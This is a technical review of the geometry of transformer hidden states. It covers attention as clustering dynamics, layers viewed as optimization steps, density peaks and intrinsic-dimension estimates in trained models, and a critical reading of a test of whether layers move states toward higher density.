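When β is large, the bumps are narrow and the smoothed density is close to the real density p. If every token moves with velocity ∇log p/β, the density changes at the rate −∇²p/β. This is the heat equation run backwards, so differences in density grow instead of evening out as differences in temperature do.

#### One cluster eventually, several for a long time

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews what happens at great depth. In three or more dimensions, for any β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point. The energy keeps rising until the tokens reach an arrangement where its gradient is zero. In every such arrangement except the single cluster, the tokens could still move in some direction that raises the energy, and the starting points that lead to these arrangements have probability zero. The tokens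 converge exponentially fast if they all start in one half of the sphere. Randomly placed tokens do so when the number of tokens is at most the number of dimensions, which for 4,096-dimensional states covers texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

A model that reached this endpoint would be useless, because it would make the same prediction at every position. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, however, tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly, as in the three-point example. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) proves that such long-lived intermediate clusters occur.

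Separate clusters may last for far more layers than any network has. According to *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026), their lifetime grows exponentially with β√N, where N is the dimension, because tokens in each cluster give almost no attention to other clusters. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds similar behaviour when tokens can attend only to earlier positions, as in GPT-style models. Irregularities in the starting arrangement produce distinctive tokens, which become the cores of the intermediate clusters. According to the paper, these clusters are more relevant to practice than the final state, which takes a time exponential in √β to reach.

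Whether attention pulls tokens toward local clusters or toward the average of the whole text depends on β and the length of the text. Suppose 500 tokens are at right angles to each other. With β = 1, each token puts only 0.5% of its attention on itself, so they all move toward nearly the same average. With β = 10, each puts 98% on itself and hardly moves. The switch between these behaviours happens when e^β is about as large as the number of tokens, so a β that keeps clusters separate in a short text may not do so in a long one. Rigollet analyses tokens at equal angles to each other and likewise finds a phase transition for long contexts.

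### Which conditions trained models break

Attention can move tokens toward regions dense with other tokens from the same text in this way only if the query and key matrices match, the value matrix is close to the identity (or at least pulls tokens in the same direction), the vectors have controlled lengths, and the feed-forward network does not undo the movement. Trained models satisfy the length condition best.

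Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, B = QᵀK. If B is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues, the density uses bumps that are stretched in some directions. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that learned matrices need not give a symmetric B. Even a symmetric B brings back the problem of long vectors, because Ilin and colleagues' formula requires tokens to have equal length as measured by B, √(xᵀBx), and normalization equalizes only ordinary length. Tokens along the directions B stretches most then get extra weight wherever the other tokens are. Burger and colleagues also show that if the eigenvalue of B with the largest absolute value is positive, placing all tokens at a corresponding eigenvector maximizes the energy. The model's weights then determine where the highest-energy cluster is, regardless of where the tokens were initially dense.

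The value matrix V can reverse the effect. If V is minus the identity, each token moves away from the tokens it attends to, and density falls. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* that the shape the tokens approach depends on the eigenvalues of V. A real layer adds up the outputs of many heads, each with its own matrices. The matrices also differ between layers, so one layer can undo what the previous one did.

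The theory also rescales the state to length 1 after every step. GPT and Llama models normalize only the copy of the state that each part of the block reads, so the residual stream can grow. If a state has length 100, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by at most 0.6 degrees. Rigollet finds that several common normalization schemes lead to clustering in the simplified model, though at different speeds. Normalization layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. In ALBERT XLarge, a model that uses the same weights at every layer, Geshkovski and colleagues report that these factors average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so treating normalized states as points on a sphere is a good approximation for that model.

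The theory's omission of the feed-forward network is harder to justify, because that network can separate tokens that attention has just brought together. Whipp also found this part of the block to be strongly nonlinear at many depths. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024), which assumes no feed-forward layer and identity matrices throughout, calls its own assumptions "still far from realistic".

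### Layers as optimization steps

*YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) gives the feed-forward network its own energy. In this account, an attention layer takes a gradient step on the interaction energy, which depends on pairs of tokens. A feed-forward layer takes a gradient step on a potential energy, which assigns a value to each token's location and sums those values over all tokens. A standard block takes the attention step and then the feed-forward step, a numerical method called Lie–Trotter splitting. A block that runs the two layers in parallel, as in Pythia, takes a single step on the sum of the two energies.

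The learned potential is the same for every text, so it is the part of this scheme that could store which regions are common across the training data, but the scheme doesn't require it to.

The steps are true gradients only for special weights. A feed-forward network with output W·σ(Ax + b), where σ is the activation function, is the gradient of a potential if W is the transpose of A, but training sets W and A independently. Zimin and colleagues treat W as a preconditioner, a matrix that reshapes the gradient before the step, and treat the value matrix in attention similarly. A symmetric preconditioner with positive eigenvalues would keep the step going uphill, but an arbitrary matrix can turn it in any direction. Zimin and colleagues therefore do not claim that transformers consistently raise or lower one fixed energy. Fernando and Guitchounts found strong asymmetry in the derivatives of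 trained steps, which also suggests that these steps are not plain gradients.

Zimin and colleagues used the idea mainly to design a new architecture. Nesterov's method speeds up gradient descent by carrying some of each step's velocity into the next, and they built the same mechanism into a transformer. Their models, with 124 million and 354 million parameters, predicted text better than a standard GPT-style baseline trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order. This is good evidence that momentum between layers helps, but weak evidence that ordinary layers optimize an energy, since carrying an extra vector from layer to layer could help for other reasons.

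#### The attention field as one term of a gradient

Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws*, approaches the matter from the other direction and asks which statistical model of language has attention as its score. In his first model, a sentence is an unordered set of points on a sphere. Among all distributions of sentences with a given average relation between tokens and what they attend to, he picks the one closest to pure randomness. He then fixes all tokens but one and computes the score of the remaining token's location. It has three terms:

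- a pull toward the tokens that this token attends to, transformed by the value matrix, which is the ordinary attention output
- a pull toward the tokens that attend to this one
- a correction, because moving the token changes the attention weights.

An attention head computes only the first term, so in this model its output doesn't necessarily point uphill. The other two terms appear because the token acts as both a query and a key for the rest of the sentence.

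Greco's second model keeps the order of the tokens and links what each token attends to with the token that follows. The extra terms then vanish, and the score for the next token's location equals the output of one attention head, up to a scale factor and projection onto the sphere. But this score describes the density of possible next tokens given the text so far, which is bell-shaped around the head's output, rather than the density of the tokens already in the text.

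The exact match also covers only one step. The formula computes attention once, at the last position of the existing text, and keeps the result fixed as the candidate token moves. A real transformer recomputes attention from the updated states at every layer, and Greco says his construction does not explain depth.

### Whether trained models cluster

The main evidence in the papers on particle models comes from ALBERT XLarge. Geshkovski and colleagues passed one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through it and plotted the inner products between all pairs of normalized states. More pairs had inner products close to 1 as the paragraph passed through the 24 layers, and the trend strengthened when they applied the same layer up to 48 times. ALBERT is a favourable case because its layers share weights, which matches the theory's assumption that every layer follows the same rule.

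Inner products between token states can rise without attention moving tokens toward dense regions. Suppose the states are orthogonal unit vectors, and a layer adds the same vector of length 3, orthogonal to them all, to each state. Every inner product between the normalized states rises from 0 to 0.9, although the update didn't depend on where the states were and the differences between them before normalization are unchanged. The plots are compatible with the theory, but a shared offset could produce similar ones.

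Informal experiments with GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT that have not been peer reviewed tested the theory more directly by computing the interaction energy at each layer. With random weights, the energy rose steadily, and in GPT-2 Large most token pairs had an inner product above 0.9 by the fifth layer. In the trained models, the energy did not rise steadily for any prompt or β tested. In trained GPT-2 Large, the tokens moved apart on average through much of the network and moved closer again only near the end. The tokens in trained ALBERT Base did collapse, but only at around layer 20, well past the 12 layers the model was trained for.

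The experimenters conclude that the architecture drives tokens to collapse and that training produces weights that counteract this. The claim about training has better support. Random weights don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because they tend to spread attention widely. Every token then receives nearly the same average vector, so the inner products rise as in the shared-offset example, without any preference for nearby tokens. In the trained models, the energy did not rise as it would have if they behaved like the idealized model. But the test used plain inner products, so some other energy that takes the learned matrices into account could still rise steadily.

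### The density of one text and the density of a corpus

All the clustering results above concern the density of one text's tokens, and a step that moves a token into a denser region of its own text can move it into a sparser region of the corpus. Suppose the states of a corpus follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and one text has two tokens, at 3 and 5. With h = 1, a mean-shift step takes the first to 3.24 and the second to 4.76. Both tokens move into denser regions of their own text, but the first moves into a sparser region of the corpus while the second moves into a denser one. In a test against the corpus density, half of the steps would therefore appear to go the wrong way, even though both are exactly what idealized attention should produce.

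Quemy's negative result for vocabulary means is therefore compatible with the particle theory, especially since averaging over contexts cancels much of the pull from neighbouring tokens. A positive result would not have confirmed the theory either, because a feed-forward network could move tokens toward regions common in the corpus even if the tokens did not attract each other.

A test of the theory itself has to use the tokens of one text at a time, as the energy measurements do. This test avoids the main difficulty of estimating density in hundreds of dimensions, because the theory gives a formula for its smoothed density in terms of the tokens present. A researcher can compute that density exactly for any β, then measure separately whether the attention output and the feed-forward output at each layer point up its gradient.

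## How the density of hidden states changes from layer to layer

Researchers collect hidden states from many texts and study their density one layer at a time. Some look for peaks in the density and check which inputs produce the states near each peak. Others estimate how many dimensions the states occupy.

### Finding peaks and the saddles between them

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, describe the peak-finding method step by step:

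1. Estimate the density at every data point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and is not among the k nearest neighbours of any denser point.
3. Give every other point the label of its nearest denser neighbour, which divides the points into one cluster per peak.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two clusters. This is the saddle, like the pass between two mountains.
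5. Merge a peak with its neighbour if sampling noise could explain the difference in density between peak and saddle.

The merging rule is

log(peak density) − log(saddle density) < 2Z·√((4k + 2)/(k(k + 1)))

where Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 16 and Z = 1.6, a peak must be about 4.8 times as dense as the saddle to survive. In 16 dimensions, this means that the k-th neighbour is only about 10% closer at the peak than at the saddle. The assumed dimension therefore matters here, although it doesn't affect the ranking of points by density. If the researcher had assumed 8 dimensions, the same distances would give a ratio of 2.2, and the two peaks would merge.

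The height of the saddles also shows which clusters are related. Joining the clusters with the highest saddles first produces a tree.

### Image networks

Doimo and colleagues applied the method to ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, using 90,000 photographs from 300 categories. The density at the input had two large peaks, roughly one for light pictures and one for dark ones. By layer 34 they had merged into a single peak. Layer 97 again had two large peaks, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artifacts, and at layer 142 they still held 97% of the images. In the last ten layers these peaks broke up, first into groups such as insects or ships and then into single categories.

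The adjusted Rand index measures how well the density peaks match the image categories, and is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. For the 300 categories, it rose from 0 to 0.55 within the last layers. In most of the network, about 95% of an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next, but at layer 142 only 55% did. The change was more gradual with simpler image collections, so how sudden it is depends on the data as well as the network.

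A density peak in a high-dimensional space can contain very few points. At layer 34, one plain-looking image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Doimo and colleagues explain that most images at this layer lie roughly on a high-dimensional sphere, with a few simple ones near its centre, much as in a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

### Language models answering questions

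Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for density peaks in the hidden states of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and included zero to five solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). For each question, they recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, after the normalization at the start of each block. They also examined versions of the models that they had fine-tuned on questions of this kind.

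In-context learning mainly affected the density peaks in the first half of the network, while fine-tuning mainly affected those in the second half. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the peaks and either the subjects or the answer letters.

| Model | Subjects, early layers, five examples | Answers, late layers, with examples | Answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
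| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

Without examples, the match with subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, Llama 3 8B had 77 peaks at layer 4, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. The peaks for related subjects, such as medicine and biology, had high saddles between them. After layer 16 the number of peaks fell to between 10 and 20, with or without examples. In the fine-tuned version, a few large clusters then held most of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each had the same answer letter.

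The strong match with subjects may come partly from repeated text. The examples came from a pool of five per subject, so if each question received examples from its own subject, all the five-example prompts on chemistry contained the same five chemistry questions. Their last states could be similar for that reason alone. Repetition can't explain the whole match, because related subjects also lay close together when the prompts contained no examples.

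A model can distinguish answers even when the density peaks match them poorly. Doimo and colleagues point out that states for different answers can lie on opposite sides of a boundary and still form one broad peak if many of them are close to it.

They also warn that density estimates are reliable only with good sampling. Earlier work found the estimates reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, though the limit depends on the data and the estimator. The hidden states in their own study had an estimated dimension between 4 and 22, with most layers below 16. In Llama 3 8B, the estimated dimension was highest around layer 16, where the number of peaks drops, so the density is least certain there. With examples in the prompt, the estimated dimension fell sharply over the next three layers while the number of peaks stayed low, which suggests that poor sampling was not the only cause of the drop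 in peaks.

#### Peaks and linearity

A change in the number of peaks could in principle show that layers are not affine. If an invertible affine map takes every state h to Ah + b, the density changes as follows:

new density at Ah + b = old density at h ÷ |det A|

The density is divided by the same number everywhere, so every peak remains a peak and the ratio of its density to that of its saddles stays the same. Reducing 60 or more peaks to fewer than 20 would therefore require nonlinearity, a map that collapses some directions, or information from other positions.

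This holds for the true density, but a linear map can change the peaks that a nearest-neighbour method detects. Suppose two groups of states lie 1 unit apart along one axis and have a standard deviation of 10 along fifteen others. The nearest neighbours of a state then come from both groups, and the method will probably find one peak. If a layer multiplies the first axis by 1,000, the groups separate clearly, even though the layer is linear and the true density already had two peaks. The shifts that Doimo and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about nonlinearity, but better evidence about which inputs the model places near each other.

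### How many dimensions the states occupy

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point approximately. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. The TwoNN estimator uses only r₁ and r₂, the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

dimension ≈ number of points ÷ sum of log(r₂/r₁)

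If the average logarithm is 0.1, so that the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the nearest, the estimate is 10; if the average is 0.05, the estimate is 20. Other estimators, such as GRIDE, compare the distances to more distant neighbours.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applied TwoNN to transformers for proteins and images. In the protein models, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch of layers, and rose again near the output. In the image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22, and the two larger models had a second, lower peak. Before training, the estimate was flat across layers.

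Language models have a similar early rise. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model it tests on Wikipedia text, and peaks again near the output in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. The estimated dimensions are small compared with the width of the states. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a typical range of 5 to 38 for models whose states have 768 to 4,096 numbers.

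#### The tokens of one text

These studies of language models use one state per text. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the dimension of all the token states within one text, which are the states that the particle theory of attention describes. The estimate again peaked in the early to middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

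Shuffling the tokens of a text raised this peak. It had the opposite effect in earlier work on last-token states, cited by Viswanathan and colleagues, which found that shuffled texts have a lower dimension than ordinary ones.

Texts that a model predicted less well also had higher-dimensional token states, especially around the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues propose an explanation for the last layer, where a higher dimension goes with a wider spread of probability over possible next tokens. In Llama, this spread has a modest correlation of 0.43 with the logarithm of the dimension of the model's output scores, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance. The texts also came from 22 kinds of source, and sources such as computer code and legal prose may differ in both predictability and dimension without either causing the other.

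#### Dependence on the choice of words

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that dimension estimates depend strongly on how many different words are in the sample. They collected eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun. One set used a single noun, another used 10,000 different nouns, and the other nine used numbers in between. They estimated the dimension of the last-token states in Qwen3-8B and seven other models.

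Hidden states of the same word tend to lie close together. A dimension estimate based on 16 neighbours therefore mostly measures how one word varies with context if each noun occurs 400 times, but measures how different words are arranged if each noun occurs once. The change between the two begins where the number of occurrences per word equals the number of neighbours, and measurements in all eight models matched this prediction. In an ordinary sample, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but with 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

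The middle-layer peak appeared in both situations, so it doesn't depend on the choice of words. A sharp second peak near the output appeared only in samples close to the switch, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. The late peaks in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen might have the same cause, but they appeared with ordinary text, where some words are far more frequent than others.

Osman and colleagues' check of each state's nearest neighbours is also direct evidence about density. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, provided the neighbourhood was no larger than the number of samples of that word. By the last layers, this share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples. In a corpus, the dense regions of the earlier layers are thus largely clusters of single words, and these clusters partly break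 up toward the output. Osman and colleagues have no full explanation for this change. States near the output may be arranged more by the word the model predicts next than by the current input word.

#### What the estimates measure

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that these estimates do not track intrinsic dimension. A layer that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of its input, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network.

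In a language model, the dimension of the last-token states could still rise from layer to layer, because the theorem limits only the dimension of the states at all positions taken together. At the input, every prompt that ends in "the" has the same last-token vector, apart from any encoding of position, and attention then spreads these vectors apart by adding information from the rest of the prompt. But Schulte and Rügamer also argue that finite texts over a finite vocabulary can produce only a countable set of states, which has dimension zero at every layer. A useful estimate of dimension can therefore describe only how the states are spread out at a particular scale of distance.

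In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, all neighbour distances grew by similar amounts in the early layers. Such growth raises the estimated dimension because it brings the ratio between neighbour distances closer to 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimate is 5.5, and adding 1 to both distances raises it to 10.5. The dimension estimates also closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

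A linear layer can change that spread. Suppose the states vary by 1 unit in one direction and 0.001 in another. A sample of moderate size will look one-dimensional until a layer multiplies the second direction by 1,000, after which it will look two-dimensional. The rise and fall of estimated dimension with depth is therefore not evidence that layers are nonlinear.

### Whether the states lie on a smooth surface

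Many methods assume that hidden states lie close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if the surface may bend sharply enough, so a test of this assumption has to limit the bending. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed such a test in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* and applied it to input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of tokens within a small distance r of a given token grows as r to the power d, so plotting the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of r gives a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly within the range where the surface should look flat, the test rejects smoothness at that token.

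The test rejected smoothness at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. These counts are not convincing on their own. At the significance level of 0.001 that Robinson and colleagues chose, about one token in a thousand would fail by chance if they had tested each token without correction. The smallest p-values, between about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are much stronger evidence, because multiplying them by the number of tokens still gives 0.01 or less in every model. One irregular token is enough to rule out a surface that is smooth everywhere with limited bending, but the test can't show what kind of irregularity is present. Its result also depends on the range of distances, which the researchers chose by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

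The result concerns input embeddings, and researchers disagree about later layers. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) proposes that from the first layer onward the states lie on a smooth surface, a different one at each layer. As evidence, he reports that six small models show low intrinsic dimensions and curvature consistent with smoothness. Robinson and colleagues, however, argue mathematically that under certain conditions almost any transformer passes the irregularities on to its output.

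A set of points can have a low dimension without being smooth. For example, two crossing lines are one-dimensional around every point except the crossing, but together they don't form a smooth curve. Applying the slope test to hidden states from later layers would address the disagreement more directly.

### A different landscape at each layer

The dense regions depend on the layer, whether or not the surfaces are smooth. In Llama 3 70B with five examples in the prompt, most peaks at layer 7 contained questions from a single subject. Between layers 40 and 77, about 80% of the questions lay in five large peaks, and in four of these, about 90% or more of the questions had the same answer letter. A chemistry question and a law question that both have the answer B would probably lie in different peaks at layer 7 but could well share one at layer 60.

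There is therefore no single high-density region toward which a state could travel through the whole network. A claim that a layer moves states toward higher density has to specify whether it means the density at the layer's input or at its output. Suppose the input density has peaks at −3 and 3, and the output density has a single peak at 0. A state that moves from 3 to 1 moves to a lower input density but gets closer to the peak of the output density. Likewise, a model of the density fitted at one layer, such as a diffusion model of activations, does not automatically apply at another. A state's density rank could still persist through these changes, because it depends on how crowded the state's surroundings are, not on which other states are nearby.

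## Testing whether layers move states up the density gradient

Each layer has its own density, so a claim that layers move states toward dense regions has to hold at each layer separately. Quemy tested it this way in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M by comparing the steps of mean trajectories with the score of the cloud they form at the layer's input. A positive result would have meant that each layer pushes the vocabulary means toward where many of them already lie.

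### The sign test

The hypothesis is that at every state x

drift(x) = D(x) · score(x)

where D is a positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. D can stretch the score more in some directions than in others, so the drift need not point up the steepest slope, but it can't point downhill. With s for the score at x,

drift · s = sᵀDs > 0

for every s other than zero, because that is what positive definite means. If s is (1, 1) and D multiplies the first coordinate by 9, the drift is (9, 1). It points 39 degrees away from the score, and the inner product is 10.

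A researcher can therefore test the hypothesis without knowing D by counting the states at which the inner product is positive. If many states fail this test, the hypothesis is wrong for every choice of D. Passing would be weaker evidence, because at any single state with a positive inner product, some positive definite matrix maps the score to the drift.

The argument has one gap, because the drift can point toward lower density even when drift and noise balance and the density stays the same from step to step. This can happen when the strength of the noise, D, varies from place to place. Noise then carries states out of the noisier regions faster than it brings them in, and the drift has to compensate. The drift equals D · score plus the divergence of D, a vector that measures how fast D changes with the state, and this extra term can point toward lower density. For a standard normal density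 in one dimension with D = 1 + x², the balancing drift is x − x³, which pushes states away from the peak whenever they are within 1 of it, as 68% of them are.

The gap is probably narrow in practice. In 16 dimensions, with D equal to (1 + |x|²) times the identity, the drift again points outward only within a distance of 1 from the centre, where a 16-dimensional Gaussian cloud has practically no states. In one of Quemy's artificial processes, D also varied with the state and the process included the extra term, yet every token still passed.

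### The result

Quemy first estimated the direction of the score at each token from its 48 nearest neighbours and took the cosine between that direction and the token's actual step. From this he subtracted the average cosine for shuffled pairs, in which each step is paired with another token's score. His second measure, the sign test, replaces the token's own step with the average step of its 64 nearest training tokens and counts how often the inner product with the score is positive. The table gives averages over the twelve layers of Pythia-160M, and its last column gives the range across single layers.

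| Directions kept | Alignment gap | Uphill, real pairs | Uphill, shuffled pairs | Uphill, single layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.008 | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37% to 57% |
| 32 | 0.000 | 48.3% | 49.4% | 41% to 59% |
| 64 | −0.010 | 48.3% | 49.5% | 40% to 59% |
| 128 | −0.004 | 48.9% | 50.0% | 39% to 59% |

The hypothesis requires 100% in every row. With 16 directions, the largest alignment gap at any layer was 0.053.

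A result near zero could also come from an estimator that can't find the score. To rule this out, Quemy ran the same procedure on Gaussian clouds with as many points as the real data, built so that the points move up their own density gradient. The alignment gap was 0.90 with 16 directions and 0.79 with 128, and it stayed above 0.6 even when the noise in each step was slightly larger than the drift. The sign test covered three kinds of D at two noise levels, and every token moved uphill in all six cases.

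He also measured how much of the drift's squared length lies along the estimated gradient, whether up or down. The share was 43% to 81% in the artificial process and 6% to 29% in the real flow. A random direction in 16 dimensions would give about 6%, so at some layers the drift seems to line up with the gradient more than chance would predict, though it points down about as often as up.

#### Checks on other data

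Most of each step is a translation that all tokens share, which makes up 76% of the steps' squared length at the median layer. Because a shared shift moves only some tokens toward higher density, it could hide a weaker tendency to move up the density gradient. When Quemy added a shift of this size to the artificial process, its alignment fell from 0.90 to 0.42. Subtracting the average step restored it to 0.90. After the same subtraction on the real data, the mean gap was −0.02 and the largest gap was 0.07.

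The result held for Pythia-410M. On text from the Pile, the mean gap was −0.006 and the largest was 0.094. For individual positions, without averaging over contexts, the mean gap was 0.05. That is positive but small, since a step with a cosine of 0.05 is 87 degrees from the score, almost perpendicular.

Multiplying the estimated score by the fitted noise covariance, the most natural candidate for D, also made little difference. The mean gap was then −0.012 with 16 directions. This check omits the divergence term.

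#### Whether the projection could hide a climb

Projecting the states onto 16 directions made an affine flow look curved, but if D is constant, the projection can't hide movement up the density gradient. Quemy doesn't give the argument for this.

Let z be the kept coordinates. Many full states share the same z, and the score of the projected density at z is the average of the kept part of their full scores. The dropped part averages to zero. So if the full drift is D · score, the average drift of the kept coordinates at z is the projected score multiplied by the block of D for those coordinates. That block is also positive definite, so the inner product remains positive. Quemy's sign test used the average step of nearby tokens, which estimates this average drift.

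The estimate is a bigger concern than the projection because Quemy validated it only on Gaussian clouds, and the real hidden states form a curved cloud. A stricter control would be to fit a density model to the real states, move each state up that model's gradient, and check whether the procedure detects the movement.

The alignment gap is so far below the artificial process's that moderate estimation error probably can't explain the difference. But the finding comes from one preprint about two small models of the same family, and no independent group seems to have published a replication.

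### What the drift does instead

A drift that doesn't follow the density gradient may still follow the gradient of some other function. The usual test is whether the layer's Jacobian is symmetric, because, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a layer with an asymmetric Jacobian cannot be following the gradient of any function. For a linear drift Bx, the symmetric part of B gives the gradient of a potential, and the antisymmetric part gives rotation.

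Quemy subtracted the average step, then fitted two drifts with 16 coordinates. One was an unrestricted quadratic drift. The other was the gradient of a cubic potential, which is also quadratic but has no circulation. He defined

circulation share = 1 − R² of the gradient drift ÷ R² of the unrestricted drift

with both R² values measured on held-out tokens. If the unrestricted drift explains 80% of the variance and the gradient drift 60%, the share is 25%. In Pythia-160M the potential recovered between 55% and 96% of what the unrestricted drift explained, depending on the layer, which leaves 4% to 45% as circulation. The exact values depend on how strongly the fit penalizes large coefficients. A penalty a hundred times larger raised the share at the last layer from 4% to 19%, but it didn't change the order of the layers.

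The circulation comes mainly from the linear part of the layers. An artificial flow with the real 768-dimensional affine maps but no nonlinearity had a circulation share of 3% to 42%, nearly the same as the real flow's. When Quemy kept only the symmetric part of those maps, which can't produce circulation in the full 768 dimensions, he still measured 1% to 23%. The projection produces this remainder, because the dropped coordinates are partly predictable from the kept ones and feed back into them asymmetrically.

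Quemy concludes that the drift "mostly descends a potential". That overstates the case, because a potential can reproduce much of a rotation if the distribution of states is elongated. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 10 along x and 1 along y, and the drift is (−y, x), a pure rotation. The potential 0.98xy has the gradient (0.98y, 0.98x). Its first component has the wrong sign, but its second is almost right, and the second component accounts for 99% of the drift's variance. By Quemy's measure, the potential recovers 96% of the drift, even though the drift is entirely rotational.

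His other measure is safer in this respect. He computed the symmetric share of the fitted linear map and found 0.53 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for shuffled data. So at some layers the map is about as asymmetric as one fitted to shuffled data. The share was largest at the final layer, which is consistent with the greater symmetry that Fernando and Guitchounts found in the Jacobians of late layers.

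Nobody has identified the potential. Part of it may reflect growth of the cloud of states, since a step of 0.1x away from the centre is the gradient of 0.05|x|². In a Gaussian cloud, such a step points directly opposite the density gradient at every state.

### Tokens keep their density rank

Although tokens don't move up the density gradient, those in sparse regions tend to stay there. Quemy measured local density as minus the distance to the tenth nearest token and converted it to a z-score at each layer, so doubling all distances wouldn't change the scores. He computed an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in these scores that lies between tokens rather than between layers of the same token. It would be 1 if every token kept its score at all layers, and about 0.08 if the scores at thirteen layers were independent. It was between 0.79 and 0.87 on Wikipedia text, on the Pile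 and in Pythia-410M.

The cosine between a token's state and the mean direction of the cloud was similarly stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. In Pythia-160M, the cosines for the first and last states had a rank correlation of 0.76.

Two other properties behaved differently in the two models. The rank correlation between vector length in the first state and in the last was −0.17 in Pythia-160M and 0.47 in Pythia-410M. For the participation ratio, which measures how many coordinates contribute substantially to a vector, the correlation was −0.59 and 0.59, respectively. In the smaller model, this reversal happened only at the last layer. Two models are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

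Density ranks may persist across layers partly because each token's state is averaged over its contexts. A mean over five contexts scatters about 14 times as widely around its true value as a mean over 1,000 contexts. Rare tokens therefore tend to lie in sparse regions at every layer, since the same contexts are used each time. Quemy's split-half test shows how noisy these means are. Averaging every token over the same number of occurrences would remove the effect.

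#### How ranks can persist without a climb

Density ranks can persist whether the states climb, descend or do neither. The change-of-density formula for affine maps extends to any invertible map F that acts on each state separately. With DF(h) for the Jacobian of F at h,

density after the layer at F(h) = density before the layer at h ÷ |det DF(h)|

The determinant measures how much F expands a small volume around h. An affine map has the same determinant everywhere, so it preserves the ranks. A nonlinear map can change them because it may expand some regions more than others.

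Small differences in expansion add up over many dimensions. If a layer stretches all 768 directions by 1% more around one state than around another, it lowers the first state's density by an extra factor of about 2,000. This would not necessarily scramble the density ranks, because densities also vary widely within one cloud. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the log-density has a standard deviation of about 20, while a factor of 2,000 changes it by 7.6.

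A centred Gaussian cloud shows that the sign test and the ranks measure different things. This reasoning follows from the formula but isn't in Quemy's paper.

- If a layer shrinks the cloud by 10%, each step is −0.1x and the score is −x/s², so the inner product is positive at every state except the centre. The layer passes the sign test.
- If a layer expands the cloud by 10%, every inner product changes sign and the layer fails everywhere.
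- If a layer expands half the axes by 10% and shrinks the other half by 10%, about half the states move uphill.

All three maps are affine, so they preserve every density rank. The last map nearly reproduces both of Quemy's findings, with 48% of tokens moving toward higher density and ranks largely intact. Part of each step also lies along the density gradient, pointing up it for some tokens and down it for others.

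#### Growth of the cloud

The expanding layer points to a possible weakness in the test. Residual streams grow with depth, and a layer that gathers tokens into dense regions could still fail the sign test if it also enlarges the whole cloud. Quemy rescaled the clouds to choose the 16 directions but not to run the test. He subtracted the average step, which removes a shared shift but not a shared expansion, and he reports no version of the gradient test that corrects for growth.

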